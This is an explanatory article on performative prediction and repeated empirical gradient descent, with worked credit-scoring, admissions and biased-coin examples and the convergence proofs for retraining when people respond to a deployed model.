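# Performative prediction and repeated empirical gradient descent: how retraining copes with people who respond to a model

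## What is performative prediction?

Performative prediction is a machine learning framework for models whose use changes the people or events they predict. For example, when a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a side road, drivers take that road and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem the mathematical form that researchers now use. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when someone apologises by saying "I apologise".

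The standard example is a bank that predicts loan default. The bank fits a model to records of past borrowers' finances and whether they repaid, and the model estimates the risk of default for new applicants. The bank then deploys the model, meaning that it starts using it to make decisions. Applicants with a high predicted risk get a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises their actual risk. Other applicants work out roughly what lowers their predicted risk and adjust their finances, for instance by changing their payment patterns. The bank's next batch of data therefore comes from a population that the model has shaped, and the correlations in the old records may no longer hold.

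The obvious remedy is to retrain on the newer data, but people then respond to the new model, so the bank has to retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues studied when this loop converges and what kind of model it converges to. Repeated empirical gradient descent, one of the procedures they analysed, is a version of the loop that takes less computation, because the bank makes only one small correction to the model after each deployment.

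### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

In ordinary supervised learning the data do not react. Each example z = (x, y) consists of features x, such as income and number of credit lines, and an outcome y, say 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model has parameters θ, a list of numbers such as the weight that a scoring formula puts on each feature. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. With the squared loss, for instance, it is the squared difference between y and the prediction. All examples come from a single probability distribution D, and the model's risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

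Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ∼ D

Learning means looking for the θ with the lowest risk. The bank has only a sample of past applicants from D, but that is enough because D stays the same whichever θ the bank picks, so last year's applicants are a fair guide to next year's.

Performative prediction drops only this assumption. It replaces the single distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the learner doesn't know this map. The bank can deploy a model and collect data from D(θ) for that θ, but it can't tell directly from those data what any other model would have produced. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

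The map is deliberately abstract. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, it assumes no particular mechanism for the shift, so the bank doesn't need a theory of why its applicants behave as they do. Because the map is so general, hardly anything follows from it without an assumption about how strongly the data depend on the model. The usual assumption is a limit on the sensitivity ε, the most that the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the parameters.

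### Strategic classification

Researchers had studied one mechanism separately before the general framework existed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant, who has features x, sees the classifier and may change x to x′ before Jury applies it, at a cost c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so if keeping x has no cost, a Contestant who would be rejected changes features only if some accepted x′ costs less than 2.

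Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates well with a child's success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. In an example with invented numbers, a school wants children from homes that originally had at least 100 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 49 more to get a child admitted. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, every household with 51 to 99 books buys enough to get in. If it anticipates this and sets the cutoff at 149, homes with 100 books can still reach it by buying 49, but homes with 99 would need 50 and don't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, though some of their parents have to buy books just to meet the cutoff.

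In the more general version, people maximise a utility u that depends on their features and on the model, minus the cost of changing:

x_BR = the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

This defines a distribution map. We draw a person (x, y) from the base distribution, which is the population as it was before any model, then replace x with the best response x_BR and keep y the same. The resulting pairs (x_BR, y) follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ.

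For their simulated credit-scoring experiments Perdomo and colleagues chose a case that one can solve by hand. Applicants want a low default score, so their utility is −θ·x, and changing features costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), which makes small changes cheap and large ones expensive. Setting the derivative of utility minus cost to zero gives

x_BR = x − εθ

Everyone shifts their changeable features by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the score. The same applicant's features under two models θ and θ′ differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the ε in the cost function also bounds the sensitivity of the distribution map. ε is larger when features are easier to change.

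In all of this, the outcome y stays fixed. An applicant who closes a credit line to improve their score is exactly as likely to default as before, which is why the behaviour counts as gaming. With the interest-rate effect, the applicant's recorded features stay the same and the chance of default changes. D(θ) covers both cases because it is a distribution over features and outcomes together. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) splits this distribution into the spread of features in the population and the chance of each outcome given the features, either of which can depend on the model. Strategic classification is therefore a strict special case of performative prediction.

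Other work studies the opposite special case, where only outcomes respond to the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on them. A student's past grades cannot change, but the chance of graduating can, and in this case the district wants its prediction to have an effect.

The two literatures also differ in what they assume the decision-maker knows. Jury knows Contestant's cost function, so it can calculate the response to any classifier before publishing it. The results of Perdomo and colleagues require only a bound on the sensitivity, not a particular cost function. This suits a bank, which can observe how applicants behaved under last quarter's model much more easily than it can specify what it would cost each of them to look creditworthy.

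### Performative risk, stability and optimality

When the data depend on the model, it makes sense to judge a model on the data that its own deployment produces. The performative risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The problem is difficult because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution. Changing θ alters both the predictions and the people the bank is making predictions about. As a result, the model that best fits the data may not have the lowest loss in use, whereas in ordinary learning the two are the same model.

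A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models:

θ_opt = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the distribution it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

In the second definition, the distribution stays fixed at D(θ_stable) while θ varies. If the bank deploys a stable model, waits for applicants to respond, and then searches for the model that best fits the new data, it finds the same model again. The bank can therefore stop retraining once it reaches a stable model, and under suitable conditions repeated retraining leads to one.

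Stability is fairly easy to check, since the bank only has to collect data under the current model and see whether any other model fits them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces contain no evidence against it. Optimality is harder to check, because the bank has to know how well each alternative would do on the data that alternative would produce. The bank has not seen those data.

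In game theory terms, a performatively optimal model is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a move first, and a follower, who sees the move and responds. The bank leads by deploying a model, and the applicants follow. If the bank knew how applicants would respond to every possible model, it would choose θ_opt, the model that does best after they respond. The school with the cutoff of 149 reasoned this way. At a stable model, the bank has instead adjusted to the applicants' current behavior without considering how they would respond to a different model.

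By definition PR(θ_opt) is never higher than PR(θ_stable). In general neither property implies the other.

### A worked example: the biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

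Here μ is the underlying relationship between X and Y, and εθX is the effect of the forecast. A stronger forecast (a larger θ) biases the coin further toward the predicted outcome, as with the bank's interest rates. The distribution of X is fixed, so only the outcomes respond to the forecast. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The loss is the squared error.

Suppose the model that produced the data had parameter θ′. The expected squared error of a model θ on those data is the variance of the coin plus the squared gap between forecast and true probability, which simplifies to

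Risk(θ, D(θ′)) = ¼ − 2θ(μ + εθ′) + θ²

Holding θ′ fixed and minimising over θ gives θ = μ + εθ′. A stable model has θ = θ′, so θ_stable = μ/(1 − ε). Finding the optimal model requires setting θ′ = θ before minimising. The performative risk is then ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and its minimum is at θ_opt = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models coincide only if ε = 0, when both equal μ, the answer from ordinary supervised learning.

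With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 the numbers are as follows. The first row is a model that ignores the response altogether.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| Performatively stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though its forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points and the stable model's are exactly right. Its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This reduces the variance from 0.179 to 0.160, which outweighs the 0.010 that the exaggeration adds to the loss.

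Retraining would not reach this model. On the data that the stable model produces, θ = 0.4 has a loss of about 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, and its advantage appears only after deployment. Starting from the optimal model does not help either, because the best fit on the data it produces is θ = 0.3, with an apparent loss of 0.160. A bank that retrained would switch to θ = 0.3, and its actual loss would be 0.175 once the coin had responded.

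There are two ways to lower performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. In the example, if Y = 1 stands for default, the optimal model has a lower loss partly because it causes more defaults among the people with X = 1. Whether this "optimal" result is desirable depends on what the loss function leaves out.

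### An old question about forecasts

Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because a forecast with any authority would change the activity it described. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is failing, and contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. He also mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy" that prevents its own fulfilment. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public prediction can still be correct. If publishing a prediction P leads to the outcome R(P), then a correct prediction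 is a point where R(P) = P, and such a point exists whenever R is continuous and keeps the outcome within the range of possible predictions. (For the coin with X = 1, R(P) = 0.7 + 0.25(P − 0.5), and the point is the stable model's 0.767.) Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find this point the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gave an efficient method for finding such predictions from data when only outcomes respond.

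Performativity is one cause of concept drift, a change over time in the distribution of data that a model faces. Most drift has other causes, such as a recession, which raises defaults whichever model the bank uses. The distribution map leaves out such changes. It stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution, whereas a bank that returned to its old model after a recession might see different applicants. In practice, both kinds of change are mixed together in the same data, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting the performative part as a separate problem.

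## How does repeated empirical gradient descent work?

A bank that wants a stable model can keep retraining until the model stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues analysed four versions of this loop. After each deployment, the bank either finds the model that best fits the new data (full retraining) or makes one small correction to the current model. Either update can use the whole distribution that the deployed model has produced, which is a mathematical idealisation, or a finite sample of n people from it.

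| | Whole distribution D(θ_t) | Sample z_1, …, z_n from D(θ_t) |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Repeated risk minimization (RRM): θ_next = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t)) | Repeated empirical risk minimization (RERM): θ_next = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i; θ) |
| One gradient step | Repeated gradient descent (RGD): θ_next = Π(θ_t − η E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)]), where z ∼ D(θ_t) | Repeated empirical gradient descent (REGD): θ_next = Π(θ_t − η (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t)) |

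Here θ_t is the model now in use and θ_next is the one the bank will deploy next. Names for the method vary a little between papers. For example, *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives pseudocode for the sampled version under the name RGD.

The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss on example z rises as that parameter increases, so moving the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss. The step size η sets how far they move. Π stands for projection onto the set of allowed parameters. If a step leads outside the set, the bank uses the nearest allowed point instead. For example, if a weight must lie between 0 and 1 and the step would take it to 1.2, projection puts it at 1. RRM and RERM don't need a projection because they search only among allowed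 models.

### One round at a time

Written out as instructions, REGD is short:

1. Choose a starting model θ_0, for instance the best fit to old records, and a step size η.
2. Deploy the current model θ_t and wait for people to respond to it.
3. Collect n fresh examples, which now come from D(θ_t).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ_t for each example and take the average.
5. Subtract η times this average from θ_t, and project the result onto the allowed parameters. This gives θ_next.
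6. Stop if θ_next is within a chosen threshold of θ_t. Otherwise go back to step 2 with θ_next as the current model.

Steps 2 and 3 take almost all of the calendar time. An example includes an outcome as well as features, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a lender may have to wait several years to see who defaults. Steps 4 and 5 are ordinary machine learning, which a computer can do in moments.

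*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between updating a model and deploying it, which ordinary training doesn't need to do. The bank could take a hundred gradient steps on its own computers without affecting any applicant, because the data change only when it puts the new model into use. REGD deploys after every step. If the sample in step 3 is a single person, REGD becomes what the paper calls greedy deploy. The paper's alternative, lazy deploy, takes many steps between deployments and behaves more like full retraining.

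### What stands in for what

One of REGD's three approximations is to use a sample in place of a theory of behaviour. Unlike Jury in strategic classification, a bank running REGD never computes anyone's best response and needs no cost or utility function, because the applicants in its sample have already responded. In the simulated credit experiments of Perdomo and colleagues, the response rule x − εθ is part of the simulator, and the learner sees only the resulting features. The researchers could use a different response rule without changing the update formula. The only derivative the bank needs is that of its loss with respect to θ, which it can calculate because it chose the loss.

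REGD also uses one gradient step in place of full retraining. This saves computation in each round, and it makes some sense not to fit a model perfectly to data that the next deployment will change. It does not reduce the number of deployments, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, because every step still needs fresh data. When the loss is convex in θ (bowl-shaped, so that a point with zero slope is a minimum), gradient steps stop at the same stable models as full retraining.

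Full retraining and repeated gradient steps can behave quite differently. Izzo and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is zθ, and the mean of z depends on θ. If that mean is θ + 0.5 and the learner starts from θ = 1, the data have mean 1.5, so the lowest average loss is at θ = −1. Once the learner deploys that model, the mean becomes −0.5 and the lowest average loss is at θ = 1, so full retraining jumps back and forth forever. Gradient steps of size 0.5 take θ from 1 to 0.25, −0.125 and −0.3125, and it approaches −0.5. At θ = −0.5 the data have mean zero and no other model has a lower average loss, so the gradient steps converge to a stable model that full retraining misses.

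The best model in this example, however, is −0.25, where the performative risk, θ² + 0.5θ, is lowest. Like the other three procedures, REGD is designed to find a stable model, here −0.5, rather than the optimal one.

### The part of the gradient that REGD leaves out

We can see why by differentiating the performative risk. Write p_θ(z) for the probability density of example z under D(θ). Then

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

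Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz

The term with ∇ℓ is the effect of changing the predictions while the applicants stay as they are. It equals E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], which the average in step 4 estimates. The term with ∇p_θ is the effect of the applicants moving while the predictions stay as they are, and REGD omits it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a simple problem where repeated retraining fails even though the performative risk is convex, and attributes the failure to this omission.

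The method omits the ∇p_θ term because the bank can't calculate it from a sample of one deployment. The bank would also need to know how the population would shift under a slightly different model. Other methods estimate the term by comparing several deployments, usually with extra assumptions about the distribution map.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes RGD as gradient descent on a "stop-gradient" objective, which treats the data distribution as constant during differentiation even though it depends on θ. RGD uses E[∇ℓ], with the gradient inside the expectation, whereas minimising performative risk requires ∇E[ℓ]. In ordinary supervised learning the two are equal under mild conditions, because the distribution doesn't depend on θ. Standard training code treats data as fixed numbers, so running it on fresh data after each deployment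 automatically performs REGD.

In the biased coin example, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model is θ = 0.267. The gradient term that RGD uses is zero there, so RGD stops changing θ. The term it omits is −2εθ, or about −0.133, so the performative risk would keep falling if θ increased towards the optimal 0.4.

### A run with numbers

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues test their algorithms on a problem simple enough to follow by hand. The model is a single number θ, a published estimate of the average of a quantity z. People respond to the estimate, so z follows a normal distribution with mean 10 + εθ. The loss is ½(z − θ)². We set ε = 0.5, so raising the estimate by 1 raises the true average by 0.5. We start from θ = 10, which would be correct if nobody responded.

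After the first deployment, the data have mean 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. With squared loss the best fit is the mean, so full retraining moves the estimate to 15. Once people respond to the new estimate, the mean rises to 17.5, so the estimate is too low. RGD instead uses the gradient of the loss, θ − z, which averages 10 − 15 = −5. A step of size 0.5 raises the estimate by 2.5, to 12.5.

| Deployment | RRM estimate | Mean of resulting data | RGD estimate (η = 0.5) | Mean of resulting data |
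|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 16.25 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 14.375 | 17.19 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 15.78 | 17.89 |
| 4 | 19.38 | 19.69 | 16.84 | 18.42 |

Both sequences approach the stable estimate of 20, which produces a mean of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Full retraining halves the remaining distance each time and comes within 0.1 of 20 after 7 updates. Each gradient step covers only a quarter of the remaining distance, so getting that close takes 17 steps. The smaller steps also affect the stopping rule in step 6, because the RGD estimate is still 0.3 away from 20 when an update has shrunk to 0.1.

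With a step size of η = 1, RGD is the same as full retraining in this example. With η = 2, it would jump from 10 straight to 20, but the learner would have to know that ε is 0.5 to pick that value.

Omitting the term happens to do no harm in this example. At θ = 10, the full gradient of the performative risk is −2.5, the sum of the −5 that RGD uses and the +2.5 that it omits. The omitted term is always −1/2 times the term RGD uses, so both are zero at θ = 20 and the stable estimate is also optimal. The coin example better shows what can go wrong.

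### What sampling noise does

In the table the learner sees the whole distribution. With REGD it sees a sample, whose average differs from the true mean by some error e. The update for this example is then

θ_next = 0.75θ_t + 5 + 0.5e

If the first three sample averages are 1 too high, 1 too low and 1 too high, the estimates are 10, 13, 14.25 and 16.19 instead of 10, 12.5, 14.375 and 15.78.

Sampling error affects all machine learning, but here, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, it also changes the distribution of later data. After the first sample, the learner deploys 13 instead of 12.5. People respond to 13, so the next batch of data has mean 16.5 instead of 16.25, and even a perfect sample from it would reflect the earlier error. Three quarters of any deviation remains after the next round. If people didn't respond to the estimate, only half would remain.

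As a result, REGD with a fixed step size and sample size doesn't settle completely. Suppose individual values of z have a standard deviation of 5 and each sample contains 25 people, so the sample average has a standard deviation of 1. After many rounds, the estimate still fluctuates around 20 with a standard deviation of about 0.76. With samples of the same size, full retraining has a larger standard deviation, about 1.15, because it moves all the way to each new sample average. Samples four times as large would halve both figures. Reducing the step size η to 0.1 would lower REGD's figure to 0.32, but the estimate would then need 90 updates, even without noise, to come within 0.1 of 20.

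Perdomo and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated empirical gradient descent (REGD) that allows for sampling noise. The target accuracy, δ, is a distance in parameters from the stable model. While the model is further away than δ, each step with a large enough sample brings it closer, much as it would without noise. Once the model is within δ, a step may move it away from the stable model again, but with high probability not beyond δ. A stopping threshold much smaller than the noise is therefore not very useful, because the model may meet it only by luck.

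The learner can get arbitrarily close to the stable model without using ever larger samples by shrinking the step size from round to round, so that later sampling errors move the model less. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that this works even with one new example per deployment, provided people's response to the model is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

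## When does it converge, and why?

Each time the bank updates its model, applicants respond, the data shift, and so does the best model. The loop converges if each shift in the best model is smaller than the update that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that three conditions together ensure this for full retraining. The data must not shift too much when the model changes, the gradient of the loss must not change too much when the data shift, and the loss must be curved enough to keep the best model from moving far.

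### The three conditions

The first condition limits the sensitivity of the distribution map, which requires a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The measure used is the earth mover's distance, written W₁. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

Suppose half of all applicants have two credit lines and half have four. The bank changes its model slightly, and the applicants with four lines close one. The cheapest way to turn the old distribution into the new one is to move half of the earth by one unit, so the distance is 0.5. (Turning the twos into threes and the fours into twos gives the same result, but costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.) The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

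W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

If the parameters of the bank's two models were 0.1 apart, ε would have to be at least 5.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, use an equivalent definition of W₁ that is more convenient for proofs. W₁ is the largest possible difference between the two distributions in the average of a quantity that changes by at most 1 when an example moves by one unit. The number of credit lines is such a quantity, and its average falls from 3 to 2.5, again a difference of 0.5. So if a quantity changes by at most β per unit, its averages differ by at most β times W₁.

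The second condition is smoothness, which limits how fast the gradient changes, both when the parameters change and when the data change:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

The third is strong convexity. An ordinary convex loss never falls below its tangent at any point. A strongly convex loss also rises above the tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ:

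ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

As a result, the gradient at a distance r from the minimum has a length of at least γr.

Full retraining always converges if all three conditions hold and ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, which means ε < γ/β. In the published-estimate example, the loss is ½(z − θ)² and its gradient is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. With ε = 0.5, ρ is also 0.5. For the biased coin, β and γ are again equal, so ρ = ε = 0.25.

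A learner can't get below the threshold by changing units. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of rescaling the parameters by a factor of two so that ε halves. The smoothness of the gradient in the data also halves, but the curvature γ falls to a quarter of its value, so ρ stays the same.

### Why full retraining converges

Write G(θ) for the model that the bank gets by retraining fully on data from D(θ). The main step is to show that retraining brings any two models closer together by at least the factor ρ:

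‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

The argument uses each condition once.

1. By sensitivity, the distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. Take the model G(θ′) and compute its average gradient on both distributions. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data, so the two averages differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. G(θ′) is the best fit to D(θ′), so its average gradient there is zero. On D(θ), its average gradient therefore has a length of at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
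4. The best fit to D(θ) is G(θ). By strong convexity, the length of the gradient at G(θ′) on these data is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Hence γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

If a best fit lies on the edge of the allowed set, the gradient there may not be zero. An inequality then replaces the equation in step 3, and the same bound follows.

In the published-estimate example, the models θ = 10 and θ′ = 15 produce data with means 15 and 17.5, so the distributions are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 apart. The best fit to the second distribution, 17.5, has a loss gradient of 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 on the first. The best fits, 15 and 17.5, are 2.5 apart, half the distance between the original models.

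A contraction is a map that reduces the distance between any two points to at most ρ times its original value, for some fixed ρ below 1. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction from any start leads to its only fixed point, provided the set of allowed models has no gaps, which holds for a closed set of parameters. When retraining is a contraction, each update moves the model at most ρ times as far as the previous one, so the distances have a finite sum and the model settles down. Retraining returns this final model unchanged, so it is stable. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together.

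Applying the bound with θ′ = θ_stable, round after round, gives the speed:

‖θ_t − θ_stable‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ_0 − θ_stable‖

Specialists call this a linear rate because the error forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Getting within a parameter distance δ of θ_stable takes at most about log(‖θ_0 − θ_stable‖/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds, where log is the natural logarithm. Going from 10 units away to within 0.1 therefore takes at most about 10 rounds for ρ = 0.5 and 47 for ρ = 0.9. The published estimate with ρ = 0.5 took 7.

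The proof uses only the second half of the smoothness condition, which concerns changes in the data. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao therefore define the ratio with that half alone, as does *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), which extends the result to data that respond only partly to the model. The contraction factor then becomes (1 − α)ρ, where α is zero in the standard setting and larger when less of the data responds, so retraining can converge at a higher sensitivity.

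*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the bound cannot be improved in general for retraining on the latest data alone. It also proves that a learner can do better by including data from earlier rounds.

### Why gradient steps converge

Suppose the bank takes one gradient step from θ, using data from D(θ), and another from θ′, using data from D(θ′). The curvature of the loss pulls the two resulting models together, but the difference between the two datasets can push them apart. Projecting the models onto a convex set never increases the distance between them.

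Perdomo and colleagues showed that for a step size η of at most 2/(β + γ), one step multiplies the distance between two models by at most

1 − η[βγ/(β + γ) − εβ(1 + 1.5ηβ)]

The first term in the brackets is the pull from the curvature and the second is the push from the response. If people don't respond at all, ε is zero and the expression reduces to a standard result for ordinary gradient descent. The pull is larger than the push if

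ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

Under this condition, a gradient step is also a contraction, so by the Banach fixed-point theorem repeated steps converge to a single fixed point, which is the stable model.

This threshold is lower than the one for full retraining. For the published estimate, with β = γ = 1 and η = 0.5, it is about 0.29, although the steps in that example converged with ε = 0.5. Shrinking the step size raises the threshold towards γ/(β + γ), which is 0.5 here, compared with γ/β = 1 for full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether the two procedures really differ or the gap is an artefact of their analysis.

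The same four researchers settled the question later in 2020. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that RGD converges at a linear rate whenever ε < γ/β, provided that the stable model lies inside the allowed set and not on its edge. They compare the current model only with the stable model, instead of comparing every pair of models. Let g be the average gradient that RGD uses at θ_t, and let d be the distance from θ_t to θ_stable. Expanding the square gives

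(next distance)² ≤ d² − 2η g·(θ_t − θ_stable) + η²‖g‖²

Strong convexity contributes at least γd² to the product g·(θ_t − θ_stable), and the response of the data takes away at most εβd². The last term is at most 2η²β²(1 + ε²)d². Therefore

(next distance)² ≤ [1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + 2η²β²(1 + ε²)]d²

If γ is larger than εβ, the bracket is below 1 for every small enough η, because the η² term shrinks faster than the η term. The earlier proof used an inequality that uses part of the curvature to cancel the squared gradients, which replaced γ with the smaller βγ/(β + γ). The new proof keeps all of the curvature and controls the squared gradients with a smaller step size.

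The step size that minimizes the bracket is η = (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²). For the published estimate, this is 0.2. The theorem guarantees that each step of this size removes at least 5% of the remaining distance, and the actual reduction is 10%.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain the same threshold in another way. Ordinary gradient descent on the fixed distribution D(θ_stable) would lead to the stable model, but the bank doesn't know this distribution and uses data from D(θ_t) instead. This causes an error of at most εβd in its gradient. The gradient on D(θ_stable) has a length of at least γd, so the error is at most a fraction ρ of that length. When ρ is below 1, the error can't reverse the direction of the step. The angle between the two gradients is at most 30 degrees for ρ = 0.5 and about 64 degrees for ρ = 0.9.

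They illustrate this with two estimates, each of which shifts the true average that the other is trying to match. With ρ = 0.5, estimates of 1 and 0 produce averages of 0 and 0.5. The stable estimates are both 0. The gradient here would be (1, 0) on the stable distribution, but on the actual data it is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees off. A step still reduces the first estimate, though it raises the second a little. The error in the gradient shrinks to zero as the estimates do, so the procedure converges to the stable model itself, not just to somewhere near it.

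### Why samples lead only to a small ball

When the model is close to stable, people's response to it causes a small shift in the data, but the sampling error from 1,000 applicants is about as large as it was in the first round.

For full retraining on samples (RERM), Perdomo and colleagues argue as follows. Let δ be the target distance from the stable model, and let each sample be large enough that its earth mover's distance from D(θ_t) is at most εδ. While the model is at a distance d greater than δ, its sample is at most εd + εδ from D(θ_stable), which is less than 2εd. The contraction proof then gives a factor of 2ρ instead of ρ. Once d is at most δ, the sample is at most 2εδ from D(θ_stable), so the next model is within 2ρδ of the stable model. If ρ is below ½, this is less than δ, so the model stays within δ of the stable model. It can still move away from the stable model within that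 range, because the sampling error there may be larger than the remaining distance.

This is why the threshold for RERM is γ/(2β). The factor of two reflects how much sampling error the proof allows. If the samples were large enough to keep the error below a tenth of εδ, the same reasoning would give a factor of 1.1ρ, and the threshold would be close to γ/β again.

The guarantee holds for all rounds together with probability 1 − p. The proof caps the chance of a bad sample in round t at 6p/(π²t²), so these chances add up to at most p however many times the bank retrains. The sample size needs to grow only with the logarithm of t to meet this cap. The proof also assumes that extreme examples are rare enough for samples to resemble the population.

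| Procedure | Condition on ε in Perdomo and colleagues | Value for β = γ = 1, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | γ/β | 1 |
| RERM | γ/(2β) | 0.5 |
| RGD | γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)) | 0.29 |
| REGD | γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)) | 0.29 |

The threshold in the last row may be too high. The theorem gives the same threshold for REGD as for RGD, but its formula for the number of REGD rounds has the denominator η(βγ/(β + γ) − ε(3ηβ² + 2β)), which is positive only if ε is below half that threshold. The argument for RERM also suggests a halving, so it is safer to take the 2020 threshold for REGD as about 0.14 in the example.

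The later analysis by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues makes this less important. They assume a bound on the average squared size of the gradients and take one new example per deployment. For a step size η, they show that

E[(next distance)²] ≤ [1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + cη²] E[d²] + η²σ²

where σ² measures the sampling noise and c is a constant that depends on the problem. The last term doesn't depend on how close the model is, so with a fixed step size the guarantee stops improving at some distance from the stable model. For small steps, the expected squared distance levels off at about ησ²/(2(γ − εβ)) or less. For the published estimate with samples of 25 and a step size of 0.1, this gives a typical distance of 0.32, which matches the fluctuation calculated earlier. The formula also shows that the ball grows as ρ approaches 1, since γ − εβ then approaches zero.

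Shrinking the step size from round to round removes this limit for every ε below γ/β, so gradient steps on samples have the same threshold as full retraining on the whole distribution.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that full retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. These are worst cases, and retraining may still converge on some problems that violate a condition.

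Strong convexity is the most surprising requirement, because ordinary supervised learning can do without it. On fixed data, gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the lowest value of a convex loss, though it may be slow where the loss surface is nearly flat. When the data respond to the model, each deployment tilts the surface, and a slight tilt moves the lowest point of a nearly flat surface a long way. For example, the function (γ/2)θ² − cθ has its minimum at θ = c/γ. If c changes by 0.01, the minimum moves by 0.01 when γ is 1 and by 10 when γ is 0.001. If γ is zero, the minimum jumps to the edge of the allowed set.

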